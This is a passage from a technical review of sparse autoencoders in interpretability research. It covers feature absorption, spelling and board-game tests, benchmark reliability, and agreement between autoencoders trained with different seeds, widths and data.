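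In 200 training runs across ten settings, no SAE recovered all 256 features or had a latent that merged two of them, although reconstruction was almost perfect. The median similarity between a feature and its nearest latent was between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting. Random directions would give about 0.34, so the SAEs had learned something about the features. But at a similarity threshold of 0.95, at most 3.6% of the features in any setting had their own latent. Doubling the length of training in one setting changed almost nothing. A further 3,300 runs with a faster and more common training procedure covered every planned setting, and again no SAE recovered all the features or merged two of them.

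Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase. The latents were 10 to 28 times as active as the true features, and in all ten settings an average input activated at least 75 latents, more than the 64 dimensions of the data. That many directions can reconstruct almost any vector, so these SAEs were hardly sparse in any useful sense. As with data that aren't sparse, many dictionaries fit equally well. The heaviest penalty was equivalent to a $\lambda$ of only 0.02 in the three-feature example, but a heavier one might not help. The similarities were highest at the second-largest penalty and fell at the largest, where even more latents were active.

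The results also depend on strict definitions. Full recovery requires a separate latent for each of the 256 features at a threshold of 0.95. A merge requires a latent within a distance of 0.05 of a weighted sum of exactly two features, so a latent that blends three features, or two features and some interference, does not count. Latents could therefore be mixtures even though no merges were found, and with such low similarities, most of them probably were.

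The study covers one SAE type, one random dictionary and one ratio of features to dimensions. It also has a confound, because turning a feature into a child makes it both dependent on its parent and 32 times rarer. The study does not overturn Chanin and colleagues' finding of absorption in small toy models, where the features were perpendicular and the SAEs sparse. But it gives a reason for caution with arguments like the three-feature calculation, which compare the losses of particular dictionaries, because training may end in a dictionary outside the comparison.

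### Features of the experimenter's choosing

Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder for SAEs, so failure on a simplified test counts against them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise describe their benchmark as a lower bound. Both arguments depend on real networks being at least as difficult in every respect that matters, which is uncertain. Putting 20 features at a time into 100 dimensions causes a lot of interference. If 100 features of similar strength were present at once in a layer of Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, the interference relative to each feature would be about half as large. A real network also learns its feature directions, and may separate features that often occur together better than random directions would.

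Other differences could make real networks harder. SynthSAEBench's correlations and hierarchies are simpler than those in text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to choose how many features to include, how strongly they overlap, and how deep their hierarchies go, and they acknowledge that they don't know these values for language models. They also warn that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include. The benchmark reproduces several results from language models, which is some evidence that its choices are reasonable, but data built on other assumptions might reproduce them too.

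More fundamentally, every feature in these datasets is a single direction because the experimenters made it one. They could represent the months of the year as twelve directions or as a single feature whose value is a position on a circle. An SAE with twelve latents for the months could score perfectly if they chose the directions, but it would have split one feature into twelve if they chose the circle. We couldn't learn from either score which arrangement a language model uses.

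## Tests on trained networks where some features are known

Even without a full list of a trained network's features, researchers can pick a few concepts that the network demonstrably represents and check how an SAE handles them. To show that a network represents a concept, they usually train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on labelled activations. If a probe can predict whether a word starts with S, the activations contain that information, and the SAE would ideally have a latent for it.

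### The first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues built their spelling test on this idea. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few worked examples and then asked it for the first letter of a word, a task it usually gets right. They recorded the activations at the word itself and trained a probe for each of the 26 letters. For each letter, they looked for the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. Usually one or two latents stood out. Choosing instead the single latent that best classified the words gave nearly the same results.

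The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. None of them had first-letter latents as accurate as the probes. At a low L0 the latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, and at a high L0 the reverse was true.

In one SAE, the latent for words starting with S had an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", even though a probe for the first letter S classified "short" correctly and the model could name its first letter. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction had a similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

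To test whether the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues ablated each latent in turn by setting it to zero. They kept the part of the activations that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that its errors would not affect the answer. They measured the difference between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other letters. Ablating the "short" latent reduced this difference far more than ablating any other latent did. When they first removed the S component from the latent's direction, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model's answer therefore depended on the S component of a latent that a researcher would have labelled "short".

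### Absorption rates

To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues automated the procedure. They first allow for harmless splitting, such as separate latents for capital and small L. Latents join a letter's group for as long as each new one raises the F1 of a classifier built on the group by more than 0.03. Next, they collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every latent in the group is silent. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest ablation effect has a similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1. The absorption rate is

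$$\frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words starting with the letter that the probe classifies correctly}}$$

They chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and report that a fairly wide range of values would have worked as well. The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out words on which the main latent fires weakly and words for which several latents share the absorbed direction. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of the model's 26, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, and ablating a latent at the word has little effect. A variant without ablation works at every layer, but it cannot show that the model uses the absorbed direction.

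In the Gemma Scope SAEs, with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000, the absorption rate was higher for wider SAEs and for those with a lower L0. The rate varied widely between letters and had no obvious pattern across layers. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

Those SAEs date from 2024. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) repeated the spelling test on 36 newer SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In a TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40, the main latent for S missed 682 tokens that start with S. A latent for the fragment "st" took its place on 306 of them (45%). Across the SAEs, the absorption rate correlated strongly with the number of misses where another latent took over (0.95), but only weakly with the total number of misses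 (0.15). Low recall is therefore a poor measure of absorption, since a latent can miss tokens for other reasons.

In the toy models described earlier, the child feature pushed the parent latent's input below zero. In the TopK SAEs, the parent latent's value was positive on most of the missed words, but it was not among the $k$ largest. Allowing more active latents therefore raised the probability that the parent latent fired when the child latent did, from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99 as L0 increased. At the highest L0 values, however, latents became polysemantic.

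### One latent or several

Board games offer hundreds of exactly defined concepts, compared with 26 in a spelling test. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small language model on transcripts of the game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used this model and a similar one for chess, which predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. Linear probes can read the state of the board from both models' activations, so missing information does not explain an SAE's failure to represent it.

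Karvonen and colleagues defined 768 properties for chess, one for each of the twelve kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, and added strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned. For Othello they defined 128 properties. They then trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways.

The first score, coverage, finds the best single latent for each property:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(i, t; g)$$

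Here $G$ is the set of properties, and latent $i$ counts as firing if its activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum. The second score, board reconstruction, uses 1,000 games to find every latent that indicates a property with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, it predicts that a property holds whenever any latent found for that property fires, then compares the predicted board with the real one.

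Splitting lowers coverage but not board reconstruction. Suppose an SAE has two latents for a knight on f3, each of which fires on half of the positions with a knight there and on no others. The best latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so coverage for this property is 0.67. With ten latents that each fire on a tenth of those positions, it would be 0.18. Board reconstruction would be perfect in both cases, because one of the latents fires whenever the knight is on f3. It would also be perfect under absorption, since a latent for a specific configuration that includes the knight is a precise indicator of the knight.

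Uninformative latents can also contribute to coverage. If a property holds on half of all boards, a latent that fires on every board has an F1 of 0.67 for it. Many chess pieces stay on their starting squares for much of a game, so a fairly high average can include latents that carry little information about the position. Board reconstruction's precision requirement excludes such latents.

Karvonen and colleagues found precise latents, including one for a knight on f3 and one for a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. Many other latents tracked surface properties of the transcript, such as particular tokens. These latents would not lower either of the SAE's scores, because both scores measure only whether the listed properties are present.

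Results from board games may not carry over to language. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that a dictionary for an Othello model used far more features at a time than dictionaries for language models do. In some late layers, the number of active features (L0) was close to 128, the number of dimensions in the model. The paper suggests that describing a board takes many features, but also that the dictionary was probably not trained optimally.

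Combining latents can also help when the researcher requires several to fire together. Zhang and colleagues tried this on image and text embeddings. In a ReLU SAE trained on image embeddings, the best single latent for the tench, a fish, had an F1 of 0.446, while five latents firing together reached 0.768. With ReLU SAEs, more than one latent was needed to best describe 13 of the 15 concepts they tested. When they included TopK SAEs, a single TopK latent gave the best score for 12 of the 15. A low score for one latent may therefore mean that the SAE has spread the concept over several, and how often this happens depends on the type of SAE.

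### Comparison with a dictionary built from labels

An SAE could use different directions from those a researcher expects and still be just as useful. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) allowed for this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* by building a second dictionary from labels and comparing what could be done with each dictionary.

They used a task that other researchers had already studied closely in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Makelov and colleagues labelled each sentence with three attributes: the correct name, the repeated name, and which of them comes first. For each value of each attribute, they averaged the activations over all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average $\bar{a}$. The resulting directions give an approximation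 of the activations for a sentence $p$:

$$a(p) \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{correct}(p)} + u_{\text{repeated}(p)} + u_{\text{order}(p)}$$

This dictionary is less flexible than an SAE, because each direction always has the same strength.

Makelov and colleagues first tested whether a dictionary's reconstructions are sufficient for the task. They replaced activations in the parts of the model that perform the task with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name over the repeated one survived. They also tested whether the reconstructions are necessary, by replacing the same activations with their average plus whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. If the preference falls as far as it does with the average alone, the dictionary has captured everything in those activations that the task requires.

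The test of control measures whether a researcher can change one attribute without disturbing the others. To replace "Mary" with another name using the supervised dictionary, the researcher subtracts the direction for "Mary" and adds the one for the new name. To make the same edit with an SAE, the researcher changes the few latents that contribute most to the difference between the two names. The test of interpretability repeats the SAE edit with latents chosen by their descriptions. If the edit works only when latents are chosen by their contribution, the descriptions don't capture what the latents do.

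SAEs trained on general web text and SAEs trained only on the task's sentences both had interpretable latents for the task. Some of the task-specific SAEs could be used to edit attributes about as effectively as the supervised dictionary. Gated and TopK SAEs did better than the original design.

These results are more favourable than those of the spelling test, but the task may be easier. None of the three attributes is a special case of another, so there is little opportunity for absorption. A task-specific SAE also has much less to represent than one trained on general text. Someone searching a model for unknown concepts could not prepare a task-specific dataset in advance. Makelov and colleagues did find the familiar problem that SAEs tended to split what seemed to be a single concept into many latents.

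### How noisy the benchmarks are

*SAEBench* (2025) combines many of these ideas in a standard set of tests, including the absorption test. Its sparse-probing test trains a classifier on a few latents to detect a labelled attribute, such as a person's profession. A later version of this test, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of 5. RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter what the model predicts about one entity without affecting related ones.

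Two further tests use ablation. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which all doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher removes the latents most associated with gender. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to the classifier for one class and checks whether the classifiers for other classes still work.

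*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* ran these tests five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The table's last column gives the smallest difference between two SAEs that would be distinguishable from seed noise if each were tested once.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
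| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, causal effect | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| SCR, ten latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the noise threshold is almost as large as the score. A more basic problem with SCR and TPP is that, with 500 latents removed, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. On synthetic data, SCR scores correlated negatively with the SAE's true quality when many latents were removed. The paper recommends against using either test.

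Repeating a test does not remove the noise from training. The paper also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. On several tests, including sparse probing with one latent, a different variant scored best with each seed. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. The other three were RAVEL's disentanglement score and two versions of sae-probes.

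Showing that a small design change makes an SAE more faithful to known concepts therefore takes several training runs, and the differences reported in many published comparisons may disappear when training is repeated. Large differences between SAE types are easier to detect. The paper does not estimate how noisy absorption rates are. It did not examine the absorption test because that test diagnoses one specific fault.

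### What a latent's label leaves out

All these tests start from a concept and look for a latent. In practice, researchers often start with a latent, read the texts on which it fires, and write a label. Those texts don't show them when the latent should have fired but didn't. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) introduces a test for such omissions that doesn't need a list of concepts.

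To measure a latent's sensitivity, researchers collect 15 texts on which it fires, ask a language model to write ten similar ones, and calculate the share of the new texts on which the latent fires. The language model is given only the example texts, not a label for the latent, so a badly written label cannot lower the score.

Most of the latents that Tian and colleagues tested in a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check whether the new texts were at fault, Tian and colleagues mixed 62 that had failed to activate their latent with real examples and asked people to judge them. The judges found 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the latent's own examples, compared with 83% of the real examples.

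Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with width in all seven types of SAE tested, including Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption, which is more common in wider SAEs, is one possible cause.

Tian and colleagues excluded latents from the averages if they fired too rarely to provide 15 examples or often stopped firing when the surrounding text was shortened. These filters removed 51% of latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger one. The results therefore largely omit the rare latents that matter most in a search for unusual capabilities.

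A concept separability score asks a different question, namely whether a latent's activations differ between concepts. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, take a dataset with $k$ labelled concepts and estimate the distribution $f_i$ of a latent's activations on each. With $M$ as the average of these distributions and $H$ as entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, the score for one latent is

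$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

The score is 0 if the latent behaves identically on all concepts and 1 if the distributions never overlap. On a dataset of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, the neurons of Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.405, compared with 0.621 for an SAE with 16,000 latents and 0.680 for one with 65,000. SAEs also scored higher than neurons on the other four datasets.

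Sparsity alone could produce part of this increase. Fereidouni and colleagues set $D$ to 1 for any latent whose activations all come from one concept, so a latent that fires on a single entry gets a perfect score, whatever it represents. A wider SAE is likely to have more latents that fire this rarely. Their experiments on removing concepts are better evidence. When they weakened each activation in proportion to how typical it was of the target concept, SAE latents allowed more selective removal than neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set the relevant latents to zero instead, SAE latents allowed more selective removal in only 19 of 40.

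The score also requires labelled concepts. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a measure that needs no labels. Such a measure can assess an SAE's latents but cannot detect a concept that no latent represents.

### Human categories and the network's own

In all the labelled tests, people choose which concepts to look for. When no latent matches one of them, the SAE may have failed, or the network may use different concepts. Makelov and colleagues raise this objection to earlier tests, including the board-game test. They based their own attributes on what researchers already knew about how GPT-2 performs the task, and the other attributes they tried worked no better. Researchers understand few tasks well enough to choose attributes this way.

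Zhang and colleagues study the possible mismatch between latents and concepts by treating each as a set of inputs. The concept "starts with B" is the set of tokens that start with B, and a latent corresponds to the set of tokens on which it fires. Comparing the two sets shows which of the concept's tokens the latent misses and which other tokens it fires on. For each letter in the spelling test, they selected the latent that fired on the fewest tokens overall while covering at least 70% of the letter's tokens.

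Only 5% of these latents closely matched their letter, and most were broader. The latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and many latents fired preferentially on tokens with their letter in second place, as if they represented "this letter near the start". A rule describing the latent for B scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 over the whole vocabulary was 0.55, so a small test set can make a rule look better than it is.

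The selection rule probably makes the match look worse than it is. If the S latent with an F1 of 0.81 never fired on a wrong word, its recall would be 68%, just short of the required 70%, so the rule would reject it and select a broader latent. Still, the latents' hierarchy also differs from the human one. Every token that starts with "tw" also starts with T, but the latent for "tw" tended to fall under the one for W, the second letter. Of 58,104 pairs in which one human category contains the other, only 0.8% had latents with the same relation, and 39% had the same latent assigned to both categories.

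Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption can reflect overlap between the model's own concepts rather than the hierarchy we expected. In their data, about half of the tokens on which an absorbing latent fired did not start with the letter in question. The "st" latent, for example, also fired on "estanding". If the network has a feature for "st" anywhere near the start of a word, a latent for it is not an error.

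But they infer the model's concepts from the SAE's latents. They count any set of inputs that activates a latent as a concept the model has learned, so by their definition the SAE cannot be wrong about what those concepts are. "This letter near the start" might be a category that Gemma uses, or the SAE may have blended two categories into one. Linear probes can read the exact first letter from the activations, but this doesn't prove that the network treats it as a unit.

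Differences between SAEs are more informative, because the SAEs all describe the same network. Gemma's activations for "short" do not depend on the SAE's width or L0, yet the absorption rate varies with both. How the network divides up words cannot explain that variation, so at least part of the absorption must come from the SAE. The comparison does not show which setting, if any, gives the network's own categories.

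## Agreement between autoencoders trained on the same network

Unlike the spelling and board-game tests, comparing two SAEs trained on the same network doesn't require a researcher to list concepts, so it can be done on any model. If SAEs find the network's true features, two training runs that start from different random weights should learn the same dictionary, apart from the order of the latents. One pair of large SAEs shared less than a third of their latents, but later studies of other networks, using other measures, report much more agreement.

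### What agreement can show

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, distinguish two kinds of identifiability. Structural identifiability means that training recovers the concepts that generated the data. Statistical identifiability means that independent runs, given unlimited data, learn approximately the same dictionary and latent activations, up to the order and sign of the latents. Researchers can measure statistical identifiability on any network but can check structural identifiability only where they know the true concepts. Nelson and colleagues treat statistical identifiability as a prerequisite for structural identifiability.

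If a latent from each of two runs has a cosine similarity of $c$ with the same true feature, the two latents have a cosine similarity of at least $2c^2 - 1$ with each other. For $c = 0.95$ this minimum is 0.80, so the latents will pass the usual agreement threshold of 0.7. For $c = 0.9$ the minimum is 0.62, so two latents that match the feature fairly well could still fall below the threshold.

Low agreement between two SAEs shows that at least one dictionary is not an exact list of the true features, but it does not show that any particular latent is wrong. An SAE with too few latents may represent a different selection of true features in each run, so the runs disagree although every latent is right. An SAE with too many latents may find all the features and use the remaining latents differently each time. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, produced the second case with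 synthetic data that had 80 features and SAEs that had 160 latents. The MCC, the average similarity after one-to-one matching, was 0.95 between an SAE and the true features but only 0.77 between two SAEs.

High agreement proves less, because runs that minimise the same loss tend to share its biases. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, normally returns the same directions on every run over the same data, but they need not be the network's features. In the earlier three-feature example, two runs that both reached the composed dictionary would have an MCC of 1 with each other and 0.67 with the true features. The hedged latent from the earlier example would likewise tilt 17 degrees in every run.

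### Two seeds, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the initial weights. To compare two SAEs, they paired their latents one-to-one to maximize the total similarity between decoder directions, then did the same for encoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7.

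By this rule, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on a layer of the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%.

A match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be a coincidence. In Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions, the nearest of 32,000 random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.15. The pairs also fell into two groups, one with high similarity and one with low, so a slightly different threshold would not change the result much. The shared fraction hardly changed when Paulo and Belrose instead paired each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other SAE.

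Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the trend better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some latents would remain unmatched even after many more runs.

Many unmatched latents were hard to describe, but some had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given only that description, a language model predicted with an accuracy of 0.865 which texts activated the latent. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity to it of 0.10 and a vague description. Paulo and Belrose infer that a single run misses some interpretable features. But the other SAE may have represented the same citations with a combination of latents, which a one-to-one comparison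 would not detect.

Overlap fell when the SAEs had more latents or allowed more of them to be active, and rose with longer training. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the loss having many local minima, so different starting points can lead to different solutions. They consider an SAE a useful way to divide up the activations, but caution against treating it as an exhaustive list of the features a model uses.

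They also warn that agreement between the published SAEs in the Gemma Scope collection may come partly from a shared starting point. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed.

### Higher agreement with tuned training

Song and colleagues argue that pessimism about agreement between SAEs is premature. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on another part of Pythia-160M and, for each type of SAE, chose the settings with the highest agreement across three seeds. TopK SAEs reached an MCC of about 0.80 between runs.

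This figure is an average similarity, so it can't be compared directly with a shared fraction of 42%, but the published details allow a rough conversion. About 83% of Song and colleagues' pairs had a similarity above 0.58. If the average was 0.80, between about half and 83% of the pairs must have reached 0.7. For Paulo and Belrose's pair on Pythia-160M, latents with the same partner in both pairings had an average similarity of 0.72 and the rest averaged 0.33, which puts the overall average between about 0.5 and 0.7. The two results look further apart than they are because they use different measures, but Song and colleagues' SAEs did agree more.

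The similar pairs also tended to have similar meanings. Song and colleagues had one language model describe each latent and another rate how alike each pair's descriptions were, on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 scored 8.3 on average, while the least similar pairs scored 1.7.

Their theoretical argument for TopK relies on one of the older uniqueness theorems, which compare dictionaries of the same size and sparsity. Like Peng and colleagues' theorem for exact dictionaries, that theorem requires perfect reconstruction and a sufficiently rich set of examples. In a small synthetic test with 16 features in eight dimensions, three active at a time, TopK reached an MCC of 0.97 with the true features, compared with 0.63 for a standard ReLU SAE.

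The theorem offers little assurance about real SAEs, which do not reconstruct activations exactly. It also assumes a set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples for $m$ latents with $k$ active at a time, or about $3.6 \times 10^{16}$ examples for 16,384 latents with only two active. This condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so real SAEs may agree with far less data, but the theorem does not explain why.

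Song and colleagues show on synthetic data that agreement between runs falls when $k$ is too high or too low, much as recovery of the true features does, so agreement could help select $k$. But agreement would also be high at a setting that leads every run to learn the same composed latents.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers can also compare SAEs of different widths. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) tested whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of indivisible features.

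"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether a smaller SAE was complete by "stitching", or inserting latents from a larger SAE into it. Some of these latents improved the smaller SAE's performance when added, which shows that it was incomplete because they carried information it had missed. Others could only replace existing latents that behaved similarly.

To test whether latents can be divided, researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE often split a latent into a combination of latents from a smaller SAE. The researchers conclude that a larger SAE's latents are not atomic, and suggest either looking for canonical units by other methods or choosing the SAE width that suits the task.

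Incompleteness is expected if a network has more features than an SAE has latents. The meta-SAE result is harder to reconcile with true features, and it fits Till's suspicion that wide SAEs learn latents for combinations of features. But a sparse decomposition of directions does not prove that the network uses the parts separately. Two features that a network uses independently could have similar directions, and a meta-SAE might learn a separate latent for the component they share.

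Peng and colleagues expected more continuity between widths because, under their recovery principle, the most common features should appear in small SAEs and remain in all larger ones. They tested this with TopK SAEs of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072, on two text-embedding models, one from Google's Gemini family and the other NVIDIA's Nemotron. These models turn a whole text into a single vector for search and comparison. Most other SAE research uses activations for individual tokens inside a language model, and Peng and colleagues call testing those a natural next step.

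In SAEs of width 4,096, about 73% of the Gemini latents and 69% of the Nemotron latents had a matching decoder direction, with a similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger SAE. Comparing how strongly latents fired across texts instead gave 60% and 66%. At width 32,768, only 49% and 39% of the decoder directions had a match in every larger SAE, even though there were just two larger SAEs to match.

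Frequently used latents were more likely to persist. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent fired strongly on more texts than a randomly chosen non-persistent one in 80–92% of cases. This agrees with the recovery principle, but it would also happen if frequent combinations of features produced stable composed latents.

### Different training data and returning parents

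If a feature belongs to the network, SAEs trained on different texts should all find it, as long as it is common in those texts. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text: the full set, the datasets built from Wikipedia, the datasets without Wikipedia, and two random groups of datasets. Between 26% and 59% of the SAE directions matched, depending on which two collections were compared. For PCA, the highest share of matching directions was 15% and the median was 1%.

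The result shows that SAE directions depend less on the data than principal components do. Principal components are an easy comparison to beat, because a small change in the data can rotate two components that explain nearly the same variance. Some of the collections also overlapped, since the full set contains all the others and the Wikipedia datasets appear in the random groups.

In the third test, Peng and colleagues looked for general features that disappear in medium-sized SAEs and return in large ones. They used words grouped by their first one or two letters, cities grouped by country and continent, and species grouped by taxonomic rank. For each category, they chose the best single latent on half of the data and scored it on the other half. The average F1 at every level of the three hierarchies was highest at width 65,536 or 131,072.

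In the Gemini SAE with 512 latents, for example, the latent for words starting with A fired on 96% of those starting with "ab". In the SAE with 2,048 latents it fired on 24%, and in the largest SAE on 95%. But Peng and colleagues had also raised the number of active latents, from 32 in the smaller SAEs to 128 in the largest. When they gave the smaller SAEs 128 as well, the dip disappeared. Having too few active latents therefore caused at least part of the dip, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's work on L0 would suggest.

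Peng and colleagues also decomposed latents, but they broke a smaller SAE's latent into a larger SAE's latents, the reverse of what Leask and colleagues did. The latent, from a 4,096-latent SAE, responded to transformations in mathematics, the Transformers films and electrical transformers. They wrote its direction as a mixture of directions from their largest SAE, which had separate latents for these subjects. On this account, the smaller SAE's latents are composed of the larger one's.

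We cannot tell from algebra alone which set is more basic, because the direction for "pet plus cat" is the sum of the directions for "pet" and "cat", but "cat" is also "pet plus cat" minus "pet". The two results may still be compatible. If composed latents occur because an SAE is allowed too few active latents, they can occur at any width, and a wide SAE with a suitable L0 might avoid them. Peng and colleagues predict this but have not tested it on the SAEs that Leask and colleagues used.

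The best latents also partly agreed across the two embedding models. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in the largest Gemini SAE had a counterpart in the Nemotron SAE whose activations correlated with theirs at 0.7 or more. These are different networks, so some of the agreement probably reflects regularities in the texts that any good embedding model would represent.

### Changing the training method

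Nelson and colleagues tried to remove three causes of instability. Most SAEs allow only positive activations, so they may need two latents for a direction and its opposite. Their dictionaries may contain directions that are too similar for the activations to determine which latents should fire. A one-step encoder may also be too simple to find the best latents even when the activations do determine them.

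For the first problem, they keep the $k$ latents with the largest absolute values, so one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. For the second, they want the dictionary $D$ to roughly preserve the length of a sparse code $z$:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

Checking every possible combination of latents is infeasible, so the requirement applies only to combinations that the SAE uses on real inputs, taken two inputs at a time. The resulting SAEs were more stable than ordinary TopK SAEs and had lower reconstruction error.

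They also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable latent activations. In the earlier layer with three directions at 120 degrees, different combinations of strengths can produce the same layer activation, so two SAEs with identical dictionaries could give different strengths and even different sets of active latents. Measures that compare only decoder directions would miss this disagreement.

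Their guarantee of near-identical results also assumes that, for each latent, there are two inputs that have only that latent in common. A correct latent for elephants would violate this assumption, because any two texts that activate it would also both activate the latent for animals. With full absorption, the animal latent doesn't activate on those texts, so the wrong pair of latents could satisfy the assumption, although the overlap between their directions would make the length condition harder for them to meet.

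The method in *Beyond SAEs* drops the encoder and searches for the best sparse description of each input throughout training. It then re-estimates the strengths of the selected latents without the L1 penalty, which removes shrinkage. It also penalises strong overlap between latents that fire on the same input. Across two image and two language settings, the method improved agreement between dictionaries by 17.6% and between activations by 35.9%, relative to the average of six types of SAE.

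The paper's synthetic tests also suggest that agreement between runs indicates how well they recover the true features. Across methods and datasets, the two correlated at 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for activations. But the features in these datasets occur independently, without the correlations and hierarchies that would push every run towards the same mistake, so agreement could be a much weaker guide to recovery in real networks.

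The new method also does not rule out absorption. In the earlier example of a parent and child with constant strengths, the correct and the fully absorbed pair of latents reconstruct the inputs equally well. The overlap penalty is zero for both pairs, because the correct directions are perpendicular and the absorbed latents never fire together. Several runs could therefore agree on the absorbed pair.

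A simpler remedy is to train on more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a strict match in the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, which still left 71% without one. How much of this gap more data could close depends on how well two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens would agree.

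Reconstruction came close to the reference much earlier, in several cases with only 5 million tokens. A researcher who stopped training once reconstruction had levelled off would have a dictionary that was still changing. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge if the data and objective determine a unique best dictionary and training finds it. More data helps estimate the loss accurately, but it cannot make the best dictionary unique or guarantee that training finds it.

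### Why the figures differ

Peng and colleagues also trained pairs of Gemini SAEs that differed in their seeds. Their results look much like those of Paulo and Belrose once we take width into account:

| Study | Activations | Width | Latents shared between two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 512 | 92% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | 87% |
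| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | 54% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | about 32,000 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

All of these are TopK SAEs, and both studies use a threshold of 0.7. Peng and colleagues compare only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also require encoder directions to match, which may explain some of the difference at a width of about 32,000. Leask and colleagues' earlier figure of 94% came from SAEs with only 3,072 latents, so it also fits the pattern.

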